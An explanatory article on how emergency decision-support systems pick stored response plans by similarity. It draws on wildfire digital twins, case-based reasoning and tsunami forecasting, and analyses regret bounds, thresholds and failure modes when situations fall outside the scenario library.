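# Choosing stored emergency plans by similarity, and how the choice fails in unfamiliar situations

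## How an emergency system picks a stored plan

Some emergency decision-support systems choose from response plans prepared in advance. Engineers simulate many possible emergencies, attach a response plan to each, and store them in a scenario library. When a real event begins, software turns the incoming sensor data into a live description, a list of measured values such as wind speed and the number of crews available. It then finds the stored scenario closest to that description and recommends its plan. Tsunami warning centres use libraries of precomputed simulations in a similar way, and some AI agents built on language models now store their own past plans. The method is fast, and people can check the plans in advance. However, some stored scenario is always the closest, even when nothing in the library resembles the real event.

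### A design for wildfires

*Digital Twin and Agentic AI for Wild Fire Disaster Management* (Morsali and Khajavi, 2026) proposes a system of this kind, the Intelligent Virtual Situation Room. The system is built around a digital twin, a virtual copy of a place updated with live data.

Simulations fill a Disaster Simulation Library before any real fire starts. Each entry records the conditions of one simulated wildfire (wind speed, humidity, reservoir levels, and the firefighters, hydrants and aircraft available) and the deployment and tactics that contained it. The library ranks the interventions by effectiveness, cost and speed of response. It is supposed to cover fires ranging from routine ones to rare ones with severe consequences.

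During a fire, the digital twin produces a live status log. The sample log in the paper describes a forest fire in dry leaves, a wind of 20 km/h blowing north, a spread rate of 0.5 km/h, a sensor reading of 72 °C, 20 firefighters, two helicopters, and trees and power lines in the fire's path. The log lists five fire trucks on one line and three on another. One figure may refer to trucks in the field and the other to trucks in reserve, but whether a stored plan matches could depend on which figure the software reads.

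An AI agent then compares the log with the library. Morsali and Khajavi limit the agent to assessing similarity because they expect this to be faster and more transparent than asking a general-purpose AI system to evaluate responses. The comparison covers environmental conditions, damage, available resources, readiness to respond and how the fire has grown over time. When the similarity is high, the agent retrieves the stored scenario and its plan. It repeats the comparison as the log changes, so the recommended plan can change during a fire.

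The system handles camera images differently. A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, describes each frame. A neural network also turns the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar inputs get similar numbers. A vector index, a database built to find the nearest embeddings quickly, then returns the stored scenes closest to the new one. The authors name FAISS, a widely used software library, for this search. They do not explain how the system combines the ranking by embeddings with the comparison of measured values.

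After retrieving a stored plan, the system adjusts it to current conditions, either by extrapolating from the responses that worked in the retrieved scenarios or by having a language model reason over descriptions of those scenarios and the current one together. A panel of supervising experts approves, changes or rejects the resulting commands. The system dispatches the approved commands to crews or drones and logs the panel's changes to improve later recommendations.

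### Similar, and similar enough

Morsali and Khajavi give no formula for similarity, no minimum score for a match, and no rule for what happens when nothing matches. They write that dispatch follows "once similarity is validated" but do not say how to validate it. They also do not test the matching. Their demonstrations come from Detectium, a Finnish maker of fire-detection systems for industrial and agricultural buildings. They cover camera placement, locating a flame in a 3D model, replaying past incidents, and projecting the spread of a fire with an expanding sphere. The paper's abstract reports marked reductions in the time from detection to intervention, but none of the demonstrations retrieves a plan, let alone one for a fire unlike those in the library. Morsali and Khajavi leave outdoor trials to future work.

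Other designs show what the missing parts usually look like. The most common similarity measure for embeddings is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Marom (2025), in *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications*, extends it to descriptions with several components, such as an image and a text. For each stored case *i*, the score is a weighted average over the components *j*:

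$$\text{score}_i=\sum_j w_j\,\cos\big(L_j(\tilde p_j),\,L_j(p_{i,j})\big)$$

Here $\tilde p_j$ is component *j* of the new situation, $p_{i,j}$ is the same component of the stored case, $L_j$ is the network that computes the embedding, and the weights $w_j$ are positive and sum to one. The system returns the *k* cases with the highest scores.

Cosine similarity can give very different fires nearly the same score as identical ones. Suppose the sample wildfire is described by wind speed, spread rate and number of firefighters: (20, 0.5, 20). A stored fire with double each value, (40, 1, 40), gets a cosine of exactly 1, because cosine compares directions and ignores size. A stored fire that spreads four times as fast, (20, 2, 20), gets 0.999, because the spread rate is small next to the other two values. Engineers can rescale the values and give more weight to the ones that matter, but the formula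 leaves those choices open, so somebody has to know which values matter.

With embeddings, that judgement depends on how the network was trained. Marom worked with arithmetic puzzles and backgammon positions. For the puzzles, he trained the network to predict the form of the solution, so that puzzles solved in the same way would get similar embeddings. A general-purpose image model has not been trained this way on firefighting plans, so it may give similar embeddings to two fires that look alike from a drone even if they need different responses.

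More important for safety, the formula returns *k* cases from any library that holds at least *k*, however poor the best score is. To let the system reject them all, a designer has to add a similarity threshold, the score that a stored scenario must reach before the system recommends its plan. If the best score falls short, the system abstains and needs a fallback, such as a cautious default, a live simulation, a general procedure or a human decision. A false match is a retrieved case that passes the threshold although its plan is wrong for the live situation. Lowering the threshold lets in more false matches, and raising it makes the system abstain more often, including in situations where the stored plan would have worked.

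Kebair and Serin (2009), in *Agent-Oriented Approach for Detecting and Managing Risks in Emergency Situations*, matched a simulated earthquake rescue against stored patterns of fires and fire brigades. They scored the patterns by cosine similarity and chose by rank and by how much of the situation the patterns covered, with no minimum score. In their first test, the two selected patterns scored 0.99 and 0.89, and the best rejected pattern scored 0.80. In their second test, later in the simulation, the selected patterns scored 0.83 and 0.80, and the best rejected one scored 0.78. A minimum score of 0.80 would have admitted a pattern that the system rejected with good reason in the first test, and any higher minimum would have excluded a pattern that fitted in the second. Two simulator runs cannot establish an error rate, but they show that the same score can mean a good match at one moment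 and a poor one at another.

### Why store plans at all

A library of stored plans saves time, because looking up a finished simulation is much faster than running a new one. Morsali and Khajavi describe the first hours of a wildfire as a "golden window" when intervention works best. Experts can also read a stored plan months before anyone needs it, debate it and rehearse it with the crews. A fixed library is predictable too, because the same live description leads to the same plan, and crews don't receive an instruction that no one has seen before.

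A library of plans that experts have already reviewed is meant to save hours during an emergency, but some of that benefit is lost when the system rewrites the plan it retrieves. In the Intelligent Virtual Situation Room, a language model may do the rewriting, and the crews are then sent a different plan from the one experts reviewed. The expert panel has to review the new version during the fire, which takes up some of the time the library was meant to save.

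A live simulation avoids the matching problem because it starts from the actual wind and terrain. *FIRETWIN* (Raha, Tavakkoli and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital twin that turns output from physics-based fire models into a 3D view of the fire, which users consult to assess current conditions and anticipate how the fire will progress. Such a model forecasts the fire, but people must still devise the response, and the forecast is only as good as the measurements fed into the model.

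A neural network trained on simulations can shorten the wait. In *Integrating Smart Fire Forecast with LLM-Powered Emergency Response*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one to turn readings from six temperature sensors into a temperature map of a four-room building. They gave the map to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, which generated advice for each room. Without live data, the model produced only standard procedures and a note that it had too little information for decisions about individual rooms. With the map, its advice was closer to a reference plan written by the researchers. The similarity in meaning, measured as the cosine between embeddings of the two texts, was 0.32 with the map and 0.04 without live data. This is weak evidence about the quality of the advice, because it compares the advice with a single plan for a single fire. The network was also trained on only 60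 simulated fires, which combined four ignition points, three intensities and five arrangements of open doors. A live system of this sort still depends on earlier scenarios, but what it learned from them is held in the network's weights, where it is harder to inspect.

Newer language models don't do every part of the job well either. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, asked six of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to predict how many people would be working on a wildfire the next day. Over 300 fire-days, none did better than repeating today's number. The researchers then gave the models up to six similar earlier fire-days with their outcomes, which is close to what a scenario library supplies. The error rose for five of the six models, clearly for three. Two open-weight models mostly copied the median of the examples, on 284 and 259 of the 300 fire-days, and that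 median was a worse forecast than today's number.

A different rule for choosing the similar days lowered the error of all six models, so much of the error came from the retrieval. The models also forecast only one number, which was scored against the staffing that agencies reported, and that may not have been the best staffing. Still, the result is relevant to any system that uses a language model to adjust retrieved scenarios. If the model tends to copy what it receives, the adjustment step will not correct a bad match.

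### The older idea behind it

The justification that Morsali and Khajavi offer for their approach is that "similar problems have similar solutions". The phrase comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that grew out of work on human memory in the early 1980s. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, set out its standard form as a cycle of four steps:

1. Retrieve the most similar past case or cases.
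2. Reuse the solution, copied as it stands or adapted to the differences.
3. Revise the solution after testing it, in the world or in a model.
4. Retain what was useful as a new case.

Their account of retrieval already includes "a similarity threshold of some kind", and one of its examples shows how similarity can mislead. A physician sees a patient, remembers another from two weeks before, and reuses the diagnosis. This is sound if the symptoms prompted the memory, but not if the patient's hair colour did. So the assumption that similar problems have similar solutions holds, at best, when the problems share the features that determine the solution. Kebair and Serin state the assumption more cautiously for emergencies, saying that if situation A seems like situation B, its consequences are *likely* to be similar.

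Early systems supplemented the assumption with models of their subject. CASEY, a program that diagnosed heart failure, reused old cases where it could. When that failed to give a correct solution, it used a slower causal model of the disease as a fallback and stored the answer as a new case. CHEF, which planned recipes, ran each reused plan through a model of cooking, looked for the cause of any failure and repaired the plan.

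Revision is the hard step to apply in emergencies. Aamodt and Plaza note that solutions are usually tested outside the system, and that in medicine the result can take months. In a wildfire, the result is known only after the crews have moved. Marom's general framework for systems that use language models for retrieval and reuse leaves out revision and retention, because there is no general way to detect automatically that a generated solution is wrong.

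Retention is also difficult because severe emergencies are rare. One of the first case-based systems in commercial use, at the shipbuilder General Dynamics, helped engineers select and fit valves. It handled about 20,000 problems in under a year and cut costs by about 10 percent. No fire service meets nearly that many severe wildfires, so designers of emergency systems fill the library with simulations. A simulated case records what a model predicts a plan would achieve, and errors in the model enter the library with the plan.

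Forest firefighting was an early application. In *Planning in a Complex Real Domain* (1993), Ricci, Perini and Avesani argued that no planning method of the time met all the constraints of firefighting. They proposed combining stored cases and outline plans with constraint reasoning, which searches for arrangements that satisfy a set of fixed conditions. The planner that followed covered the first attack on a fire and was part of a decision-support system called Charade. *Interactive Case-Based Planning for Forrest Fire Management* (Avesani, Perini and Ricci, 2000) describes the planner's local similarity metric, which can weigh features differently in different parts of the library. A constraint solver dealt mainly with timing. The 1993 design used time constraints both to fit an old plan to the new fire and to schedule the resources. This account of adaptation is more specific than the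 one in the 2026 proposal.

Charade's case library also began with imagined fires. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the team created virtual scenarios, had an expert simulate the decisions, and used the results to start the library. A follow-up project adapted the system for France, where the civil security service agreed to try it in shadow mode, running it alongside real operations without letting it direct them. CORDIS gives the 1996 fire season as the target for real use. The project descriptions set out intentions and don't report how often the retrieved plan was the right one.

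### Three ways to be outside a library

Morsali and Khajavi criticize rule-based systems in their review of older methods because disasters bring new situations that static rules do not cover. A library of fixed scenarios has the same limit. Machine-learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the situations used to build a model or library. A live emergency can be outside a scenario library in three ways.

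A new emergency can be more extreme than any scenario in the library. Suppose the strongest wind in any stored wildfire scenario is 60 km/h and today's wind is 90 km/h. The closest scenario will probably be one with a 60 km/h wind, and its plan may place crews on a line that the fire crosses before they are ready.

A new situation may have no close match in the library even when each of its measured values falls within the range of the stored scenarios. For example, the library may contain fires in strong wind and fires fought with half the usual crews, but no fire that combines the two. This is a coverage gap, a kind of situation that can occur but has no adequate scenario in the library.

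A live situation can also differ from a stored scenario in something that the description omits. If the only bridge out of a valley is closed but the status log has no entry for bridges, the live description may match every value of a stored scenario in which the bridge was open and the plan sent evacuees across it. This is called perceptual aliasing, which occurs when two situations that need different plans produce the same sensor readings or live description. Coarse descriptions make it more likely. *A Simulation-Grounded Agentic VLM Framework for Wildfire Monitoring and Reporting* (2026) describes simulated fires tagged for retrieval by broad environmental regime, without continuous measurements of the current incident, so two fires at opposite ends of one regime can carry the same tag.

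An answer can be right even when the fire is outside the library. When Xie and colleagues tried their network on a real fire in a test building, safety limits kept the peak temperature to about 62 °C, cooler than in the simulated case they compared it with. The reconstructed temperatures were somewhat too high, which is the safer error, but they rose and fell with the measured ones. A stored plan can likewise suit a fire that nobody simulated, and a system that abstained in every new situation would seldom recommend anything.

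A threshold on the similarity score may catch the first two cases but not the third. A 90 km/h wind lowers the score, provided the similarity measure gives wind enough weight. An unusual combination also lowers it, though perhaps only slightly if the library holds near neighbours on either side. With the closed bridge, the plan still gets the score of a perfect match, so no threshold can catch the error. The system needs another measurement, or someone on the approving panel who knows about the bridge.

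## When a similar situation calls for the same plan

A stored plan can safely be used for a fire that nobody simulated if small differences between situations only slightly change how well each plan works. This condition limits regret, which is how much worse the retrieved plan does than the best plan for the actual situation. The limit doesn't hold where a small difference greatly changes how well a plan works, or where the live description omits something important, as with the closed bridge.

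### An upper limit on regret

The loss from using plan $p$ in situation $s$ is $C(p,s)$, measured for example in hectares burned. The live situation $s$ is at distance $d$ from the closest stored scenario, $s_0$. The library returns $p_0$, the plan with the lowest loss in $s_0$. The plan with the lowest loss in $s$ is $p^*$, which may differ from $p_0$. The regret is $C(p_0,s)-C(p^*,s)$.

Now assume that the cost of every plan changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The limit follows in three steps:

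1. Moving from the stored scenario to the live situation adds at most $Ld$ to the cost of the recommended plan, so $C(p_0,s)\le C(p_0,s_0)+Ld$.
2. In the stored scenario no plan is cheaper than $p_0$, so $C(p_0,s_0)\le C(p^*,s_0)$.
3. Moving back to the live situation changes the cost of $p^*$ by at most $Ld$, so $C(p^*,s_0)\le C(p^*,s)+Ld$.

Together these give

$$C(p_0,s)-C(p^*,s)\le 2Ld.$$

The factor of two is needed because, between the stored scenario and the current situation, the recommended plan may get worse while the other plan gets better. If each km/h of wind changes the loss under any plan by at most 3 hectares, a difference of 10 km/h changes each plan's loss by at most 30 hectares, so the recommended plan has a regret of at most 60 hectares. Zhuang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction Framework for Power System Stochastic Operation*, derive a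 limit of the same form for scheduling electricity, with one term for each of the two plans.

By the same reasoning, if $p_0$ beats every other plan in its own scenario by more than $2Ld$, it is still the best plan in the live situation. With $L$ again at 3 hectares per km/h, a plan that wins by 300 hectares is guaranteed to stay best until the wind differs by 50 km/h, but one that wins by 30 hectares only until it differs by 5 km/h. Each scenario should therefore have its own similarity threshold. This may partly explain why no single minimum score suited both of Kebair and Serin's simulated rescues.

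If the simulated cost of a plan can be wrong by up to $e$, the plan chosen by simulation may not be the best one for the stored scenario, and the limit on regret rises to $2Ld+2e$. Regret can then be as high as $2e$ even when the current situation matches the stored scenario exactly.

Long sequences of decisions loosen it further. *Provable Performance Bounds for Digital Twin-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks* (2025) studies controllers trained in a digital twin and then moved to the real network. It compares states using a bisimulation metric, a distance based on their immediate rewards and the states they lead to. For a controller that is optimal in the twin, the regret is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest distance between a real state and its virtual counterpart, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The multiplier is 20 at $\gamma=0.9$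 and 200 at $\gamma=0.99$.

In practice, nobody knows $L$ for a wildfire. Engineers can estimate it by running the same plans in neighbouring scenarios, but the steepest change may lie between two of the scenarios they run, so the estimate may be too low but never too high.

### Where costs jump

Suppose a river holds a fire back until the wind reaches 70 km/h, when embers begin to cross. If crews defend the river, 50 hectares burn below that speed and 2,000 above it. If they fall back to a road, 400 hectares burn either way. The closest stored scenario has a wind of 68 km/h, so its plan is to defend the river. If the actual wind is 72 km/h, that plan has a regret of 1,600 hectares, although the two situations differ by only 4 km/h in wind speed.

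No value of $L$ covers this case, because the cost jumps by 1,950 hectares between winds of 69.9 and 70.1 km/h, and the jump stays the same size however close the two winds are on either side of 70 km/h. A stricter similarity threshold doesn't help, because a scenario just below 70 km/h can be arbitrarily close to a fire just above it. A falling tree that cuts the only road causes the same kind of jump. Zhuang and colleagues give an example from electricity, where a slight rise in demand past a safety limit brings extra adjustments and penalty costs.

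If designers know where a jump is, they can split the library there and compare a live fire only with scenarios on the same side. The limit then holds within each part. This also requires a wind gauge accurate enough to distinguish 68 km/h from 72.

### One description, two situations

With perceptual aliasing, a plan can have regret even when the distance is zero, because situations that need different plans share the same description. Suppose the bridge out of the valley is open in 90 percent of the fires that produce a given live description. Sending evacuees across it has a regret of 0 when it is open and 100 when it is closed. Sending them by a longer road has a regret of 8 when the bridge is open and 0 when it is closed. The average regret is 10 for the bridge and 7.2 for the longer road, so the library should recommend the longer road even though the bridge is usually open.

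With these two plans, no similarity measure or threshold can bring the average below 7.2, because the software receives the same description in both situations.

A scenario tree is a planning tool that groups possible histories into nodes and imposes one decision on all the histories in a node. Bruneel, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2026) prove in *Regret-Based Scenario-Tree Construction for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Deterministic Constraints* that the average regret at a node is zero only if a single decision is optimal for almost all of its histories. An aliased description works like a node because it imposes one plan on different situations. In the example, a phone call to find out whether the bridge is open would split the node and is worth up to 7.2 per fire.

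### Which differences count

Even when the description contains everything relevant, the choice of scenario depends on how the similarity measure weighs one value against another. Take a live fire with a wind of 52 km/h and 20 firefighters, and a library with two scenarios. The distance is

$$d=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta\text{wind}}{a}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta\text{crew}}{b}\right)^2}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the scales by which the designer divides the two differences.

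| Stored scenario | Wind (km/h) | Firefighters | Plan | Distance with *a* = 20, *b* = 5 | Distance with *a* = 5, *b* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | Attack the fire | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| B | 55 | 6 | Evacuate | 2.8 | 0.9 |

The system recommends an attack with the first pair of scales and evacuation with the second. The recommendation changes when $a$ is about 1.6 times $b$, which means that a difference of one firefighter counts as much as a difference of 1.6 km/h in wind speed.

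A common way to avoid choosing scales by hand is to divide each value by its range in the library. The recommendation then depends on unrelated scenarios. If wind speeds in the library span 60 km/h and crew sizes span 30 people, A is closer. Adding a scenario that widens the crew range to 40 makes B closer, even though the fire, A and B have not changed.

The limit on regret suggests a better rule: scaling each value by how much it can change a plan's loss. Suppose that one km/h of wind changes any plan's loss by at most 30 hectares and one firefighter changes it by at most 20. A's differences from the live fire can then change a plan's loss by up to 660 hectares (22 × 30), and B's by up to 370 (3 × 30 + 14 × 20), so B gives the tighter limit. These sensitivities must come from simulations or experts, and they vary from place to place because wind matters more in dry forest than in wet pasture.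 The local similarity metric in the Charade firefighting planner allowed for this variation.

Software can also learn the weights. *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning*, a 2006 review by Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues, describes experiments by Wilke and Bergmann that compared two ways of learning them. One maximised the number of correct classifications, and the other minimised the cost of decisions. The second led to lower decision costs, but it requires past cases with known costs, and few such cases exist for severe fires.

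Both plans may also be wrong. This small library has no entry for a strong wind with a full crew, and the best response might be to evacuate while the crew protects the road out. Changing the weights only affects which of the two stored plans the system picks.

### Comparing scenarios by their plans

Some researchers drop measured values altogether and compare scenarios by what happens when their plans are swapped. Zhuang and colleagues start from the opportunity cost of using scenario A's plan in scenario B, which is its regret there. They add the regret of B's plan in A, and the sum is the distance between the two:

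$$d(A,B)=\big[C(p_A,B)-C(p_B,B)\big]+\big[C(p_B,A)-C(p_A,A)\big]$$

Two fires with very different winds are close by this measure if either plan would work for both. Fires with winds of 68 and 72 km/h are far apart if the river plan works in only one of them. In two studies of power scheduling, Zhuang and colleagues used this measure to pick a few representative scenarios from a large set. The resulting schedules cost less than 0.1 percent more than the optimum, and the gap was up to ten times smaller than with nine other methods.

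*Problem-Driven Scenario Clustering in Stochastic Optimization* (2021) similarly groups scenarios by the costs they produce, which reveals similarities that the measured values hide.

The method has to evaluate every plan in every scenario, which takes $N^2$ evaluations for $N$ scenarios, so a library of 1,000 needs a million. These can run in parallel, but *A scenario-cluster-based and enhanced progressive hedging algorithm* (2026), which uses the same kind of distance, notes that this step can still take a great deal of time and fills in the matrix from a simplified version of the problem. In reinforcement learning, *MICo* (2021) reports the same trade-off for the bisimulation metric, which gives good guarantees for treating two states as one but has been hard to compute at scale or while a system is running.

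Planners can calculate the distance between two stored scenarios in advance, but to calculate the distance to a live fire, they need to know how well each plan would work in that fire. Finding out means running the live simulations that the library was meant to replace. Bruneel and colleagues partly avoid this problem by training a model in advance to estimate the cost of each decision, then using its quick estimates to group new scenarios. In tests on energy storage and production planning, their trees led to better decisions than trees of the same size built by sampling or by statistical distance, even where the trained model made poor decisions when used alone. Rough estimates of regret can therefore be good enough for grouping, at least in problems like those the model was trained on.

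### When one error is worse than the other

The summed distance between two scenarios is the same whether the system wrongly chooses to attack the fire or to evacuate, but the consequences differ. Attacking a fire that calls for evacuation can kill people, while evacuating from a fire that crews could have stopped is expensive and disruptive.

Tsunami forecasting has a method that treats the two directions separately. Its designers developed it for S-net, a network of 150 pressure gauges on the seabed along the Japan Trench. Let $O_i$ be the largest pressure change observed so far at station $i$, and $C_i$ the corresponding value in a stored simulation. Three indices compare them:

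$$R=\frac{\sum_i O_iC_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i O_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i C_i^2}}$$

$$\text{VRO}=1-\frac{\sum_i (O_i-C_i)^2}{\sum_i O_i^2}\qquad \text{VRC}=1-\frac{\sum_i (O_i-C_i)^2}{\sum_i C_i^2}$$

$R$, the correlation, is the cosine similarity used for embeddings. It depends on where the wave is, not on how big it is. The other two are variance reductions, which measure how much of the signal remains after subtracting the mismatch. VRO divides the mismatch by the size of the observed wave, and VRC divides it by the size of the stored one. All three equal 1 for a perfect match.

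The difference between VRO and VRC becomes clear with $\alpha$, the overall size of the stored wave divided by that of the observed wave. Expanding the squares gives

$$\text{VRO}=2\alpha R-\alpha^2,\qquad \text{VRC}=\frac{2R}{\alpha}-\frac{1}{\alpha^2}.$$

If a stored wave has exactly the right shape ($R=1$) but is half the observed size, VRO is 0.75 and VRC is 0. If it is twice the observed size, VRO is 0 and VRC is 0.75. VRO therefore gives a higher score to a stored wave that is too small than to one that is too large by the same factor. Choosing a wave that is too small is the more dangerous error, because people on the coast then receive a forecast that is too low.

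The designers demonstrated this with a simulation of the 2011 Tohoku tsunami. With VRO as the only index and a minimum of 0, even the smallest tsunamis in the library, from magnitude 7.0 earthquakes, passed. A stored wave close to zero has a VRO close to zero, so any slight resemblance lifts it above the minimum. Raising the minimum to 0.5 still let through a tsunami from a magnitude 8.6 earthquake, with a VRO of 0.515 and a VRC of −0.972. These two values give an $\alpha$ of about 0.50 and an $R$ of about 0.77, which means the stored wave was about half the observed size. Only VRC revealed the mismatch, since the wave would also have passed a minimum correlation of 0.7.

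Using all three indices reduces the problem but does not remove it. The designers built a trial library from 1,890 possible earthquakes and accepted a scenario only if its VRO and VRC were at least 0 and its $R$ was at least 0.7. One test simulated an event already in the library, a magnitude 8.0 earthquake off the Boso Peninsula, near Tokyo. Five minutes after the simulated earthquake, 16 scenarios passed, including the event itself. At ten minutes, a scenario that had failed the first check passed with a VRO of 0.78, a VRC of 0.30 and an $R$ of 0.97, although its wave was about 56 percent of the observed size. The designers suggest a stricter minimum for VRC, such as 0.5, which would have excluded that scenario.

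Strict thresholds can also rule out the correct scenario. In the stored simulations, the seabed moves all at once, while a real rupture can take minutes. When the designers spread the Boso earthquake over five minutes, the VRO of the correct scenario fell to −0.06 and the system rejected it. Shifting the stored record by three minutes brought the VRO back to 0.93.

The simulated Tohoku tsunami was harder to match because the earthquake's slip pattern was more complex than any in the library. Fifty scenarios passed, but none scored above 0.7 on both variance reductions, the threshold researchers generally use to accept a match. Their predicted wave heights along the coast were still fairly accurate, with a VRO of at least 0.69 and a VRC of at least 0.57. A system that required 0.7 offshore would have selected no scenario, even though its library contained useful forecasts. All these tests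 compare one simulation with another, so they do not measure errors in the wave model itself.

The method also keeps every scenario that passes, so forecasters see a range of possible wave heights. A wildfire system could do the same and compare the plans by how harmful each would be if it were wrong. Suppose attacking a fire that needs evacuation has a regret of 100, and evacuating from a fire that crews could have stopped has a regret of 10. If $q$ is the probability that the fire needs evacuation, the average regret is $100q$ for attacking and $10(1-q)$ for evacuating. Evacuating is better whenever $q$ is above about 9 percent, even if attacking is the plan for the closest scenario and most of the others that pass.

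### Doubts within case-based reasoning

Researchers in case-based reasoning have questioned the similarity assumption since at least the 1980s. Boi Faltings proved that, for prediction tasks, similar problems have similar solutions on average, but the plan chosen in a particular case can still be very wrong. Leake and Wilson (1999) divide the assumption into two conditions and point out that neither is assured. The first, problem-solution regularity, is that similar problems have similar solutions. The second, problem-distribution regularity, is that new problems resemble the ones already in the library.

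Wilson (2001), in *Case-Base Maintenance*, gives two formulas. The first compares the distance the system uses to retrieve cases with a "real distance", by which an outside evaluator judges how useful a stored solution is for the new problem. For each problem, the formula takes the cases that the system ranks closest and calculates the share whose real distance is within a chosen margin of the best in the library. The average of these shares over all problems is the problem-solution regularity. If a fire service replayed 20 past fires, and in 14 of them the retrieved plan came within 10 hectares of the best stored plan, the regularity would be 0.7. The second formula gives the share of new problems that have a stored case within a chosen distance.

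A library can do well on the second measure and badly on the first if it has a close match for nearly every fire but the matched plan is often wrong. The first measure is also limited, because it compares the retrieved plan only with others in the library. If every stored plan is bad for a fire, retrieving the least bad one still counts as a success.

The second measure takes almost no extra computation, since the system already computes the distances. The first requires someone to work out how every stored plan would have done in every test fire, which Wilson suggests doing offline.

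Regularity can also decline after a system enters service. Wilson mentions a route planner whose stored routes fail when roads close, and tests a milder change by predicting tuition fees at 1,302 colleges under simulated inflation. In a typical run with inflation of 2 percent a year over 15 years, the average error was 18 percent with the original cases and 17 percent when the system kept adding new ones. It fell to 14 percent when the system detected the trend and corrected the old cases. But steady inflation is easy to correct. A new housing estate at the edge of a forest changes the right plan only there, and no trend in past errors would reveal it.

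A different remedy is to retrieve the case that is easiest to adapt. Smyth and Keane, in *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design*, tested this with Déjà Vu, a program that writes control software for vehicles carrying steel coils around a mill. Déjà Vu has small adaptation rules, such as one that changes a vehicle from one speed to two. During retrieval, it discards any case that these rules can't adapt to the new problem. It then checks for side effects, such as a faster vehicle running out of power, and picks the case that needs the least change.

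With 45 cases from a single mill layout, retrieval by ordinary similarity found the most adaptable case for 70 percent of the problems. With 120 cases from eight layouts, the figure fell to 12 percent, because retrieval ranked cases from the same layout, whose named parts matched exactly, above cases from other layouts that were easier to adapt. Adaptation-guided retrieval found the most adaptable case every time and cut the total solution time for 45 problems from 280 seconds to 120. Its perfect score is less surprising than it looks, since the method chooses cases using the same rules that make them adaptable. The drop from 70 to 12 percent matters more for emergencies, because a wildfire library that covers several regions could likewise rank a scenario with familiar place names above one with the right fire behaviour.

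The method depends on adaptation knowledge that experts have to write for each field. Déjà Vu needed ten strategies for handling side effects in addition to its rules for individual changes. A plan that is easy to adapt can also still lead to a bad outcome, such as putting a crew in the wrong place.

Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe a simpler safeguard, validated retrieval, which Simoudis and Miller proposed in 1990. Each stored case includes tests and their results. The system runs the same tests on the new problem and accepts the case only if all the results agree. A stored evacuation plan could include the test "is the bridge open?" This would catch the aliased valley if the plan's author thought of the bridge and someone can check it in time.

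### Storing the reasons for failure

A system can also learn such conditions from its own failures. *Storing and Indexing Plan Derivations through Explanation-based Analysis of Retrieval Failures*, by Ihrig and Kambhampati, describes a planner that does this for deliveries. In their example, a stored plan flies one package to an airport, and a new problem adds a second package. The planner can easily extend the old plan if the second package is on the plane's route, but every attempt fails if it isn't. After such a failure, the planner identifies the conditions that caused it and stores them with the old plan. It then solves the problem another way and stores the new plan beneath the old one. When the same conditions recur, the planner skips the old plan and retrieves the new one.

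Ihrig and Kambhampati compared this method with ordinary similarity and with planning from scratch on sets of 30 problems. All three solved every problem. For deliveries with four packages, planning from scratch took 2,967 seconds in total, ordinary similarity took 916, and retrieval with stored failure reasons took 32. In an artificial planning problem designed so that goals conflict, ordinary similarity took 41 seconds and planning from scratch took 21, so retrieving misleading cases was slower than having no library. These tests favoured the method because they used only problems for which a similar case had already failed once.

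For wildfires, a stored reason could settle the choice between plans A and B when the weights do not. If simulations show that an attack by 20 firefighters fails in winds above 45 km/h, engineers can attach that limit to plan A. A current wind of 52 km/h then rules out plan A under either pair of scales. The system still has to decide whether plan B is a close enough match to use or whether to abstain.

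Unlike an emergency service, the delivery planner could fail inside a computer, losing only a few seconds, and had a complete planner that could explain the failure and find another solution. Dignum (2022), in *Social Practices*, observes that in crisis management a large case library is hard to assemble and cannot grow by trial and error, because the consequences of mistakes are too serious. Engineers would have to simulate failures by running each stored plan in altered versions of its scenario until it breaks down. The conditions they then add to the plans would prevent only failures that someone has simulated. Each condition also narrows the range of fires in which its plan applies, so the library needs more plans to cover the rest.

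## How much a library of scenarios can cover

Each variable used to describe an emergency multiplies the number of scenarios the library needs. Suppose engineers describe a fire by eight variables, including wind speed, humidity, slope and the number of crews. Simulating every combination of five levels of each takes $5^8$, or 390,625, runs. With ten levels of each, the number rises to 100 million. At one hour per run on one machine, the smaller set takes about 45 years and the larger one about 11,400. These figures assume one run per scenario, so comparing ten plans in each would multiply them by ten.

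A thousand machines would finish the smaller set in 16 days, so a well-funded agency could build it. But with five levels of each variable, stored wind speeds from 0 to 100 km/h would be 25 km/h apart, and the wind at a live fire could differ from the nearest stored speed by 12.5 km/h. If each km/h changes a plan's loss by up to 3 hectares, the limit on regret from wind alone is 75 hectares. Halving the gaps would take nine levels of each variable and 43 million runs, 110 times as many as the smaller set.

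Libraries built for tsunami forecasting are much smaller. *Development of Real-Time Tsunami Inundation Forecast Method* (Yamamoto, Aoi and colleagues, 2017) describes the 1,890-entry trial library for S-net and a second one with 3,282 simulated tsunamis. Even the larger library has only half the 6,561 entries needed for a grid of eight variables with three levels each. The comparison is a little unfair, because the forecasters didn't need a full grid. They were concerned only with the Japan Trench, and took the 1,890 sources from an existing hazard assessment.

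Yamamoto and colleagues nevertheless write that finite time and computing power make it impossible to simulate every possible source. Aoi, Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Development and Utilization of Real-Time Tsunami Inundation Forecast System Using S-net Data*, describe a later library as "assuming all the possible tsunami sources" that affect its target region. That can only mean the sources its designers thought possible, at the spacing they chose. Extreme tsunamis are the hardest to cover. The 2011 Tohoku tsunami was close to the largest in the 1,890-entry library, and many stored waves failed to match it because they were too small. The library would have had few entries close to an even larger tsunami, and nearly all of them would have underestimated it.

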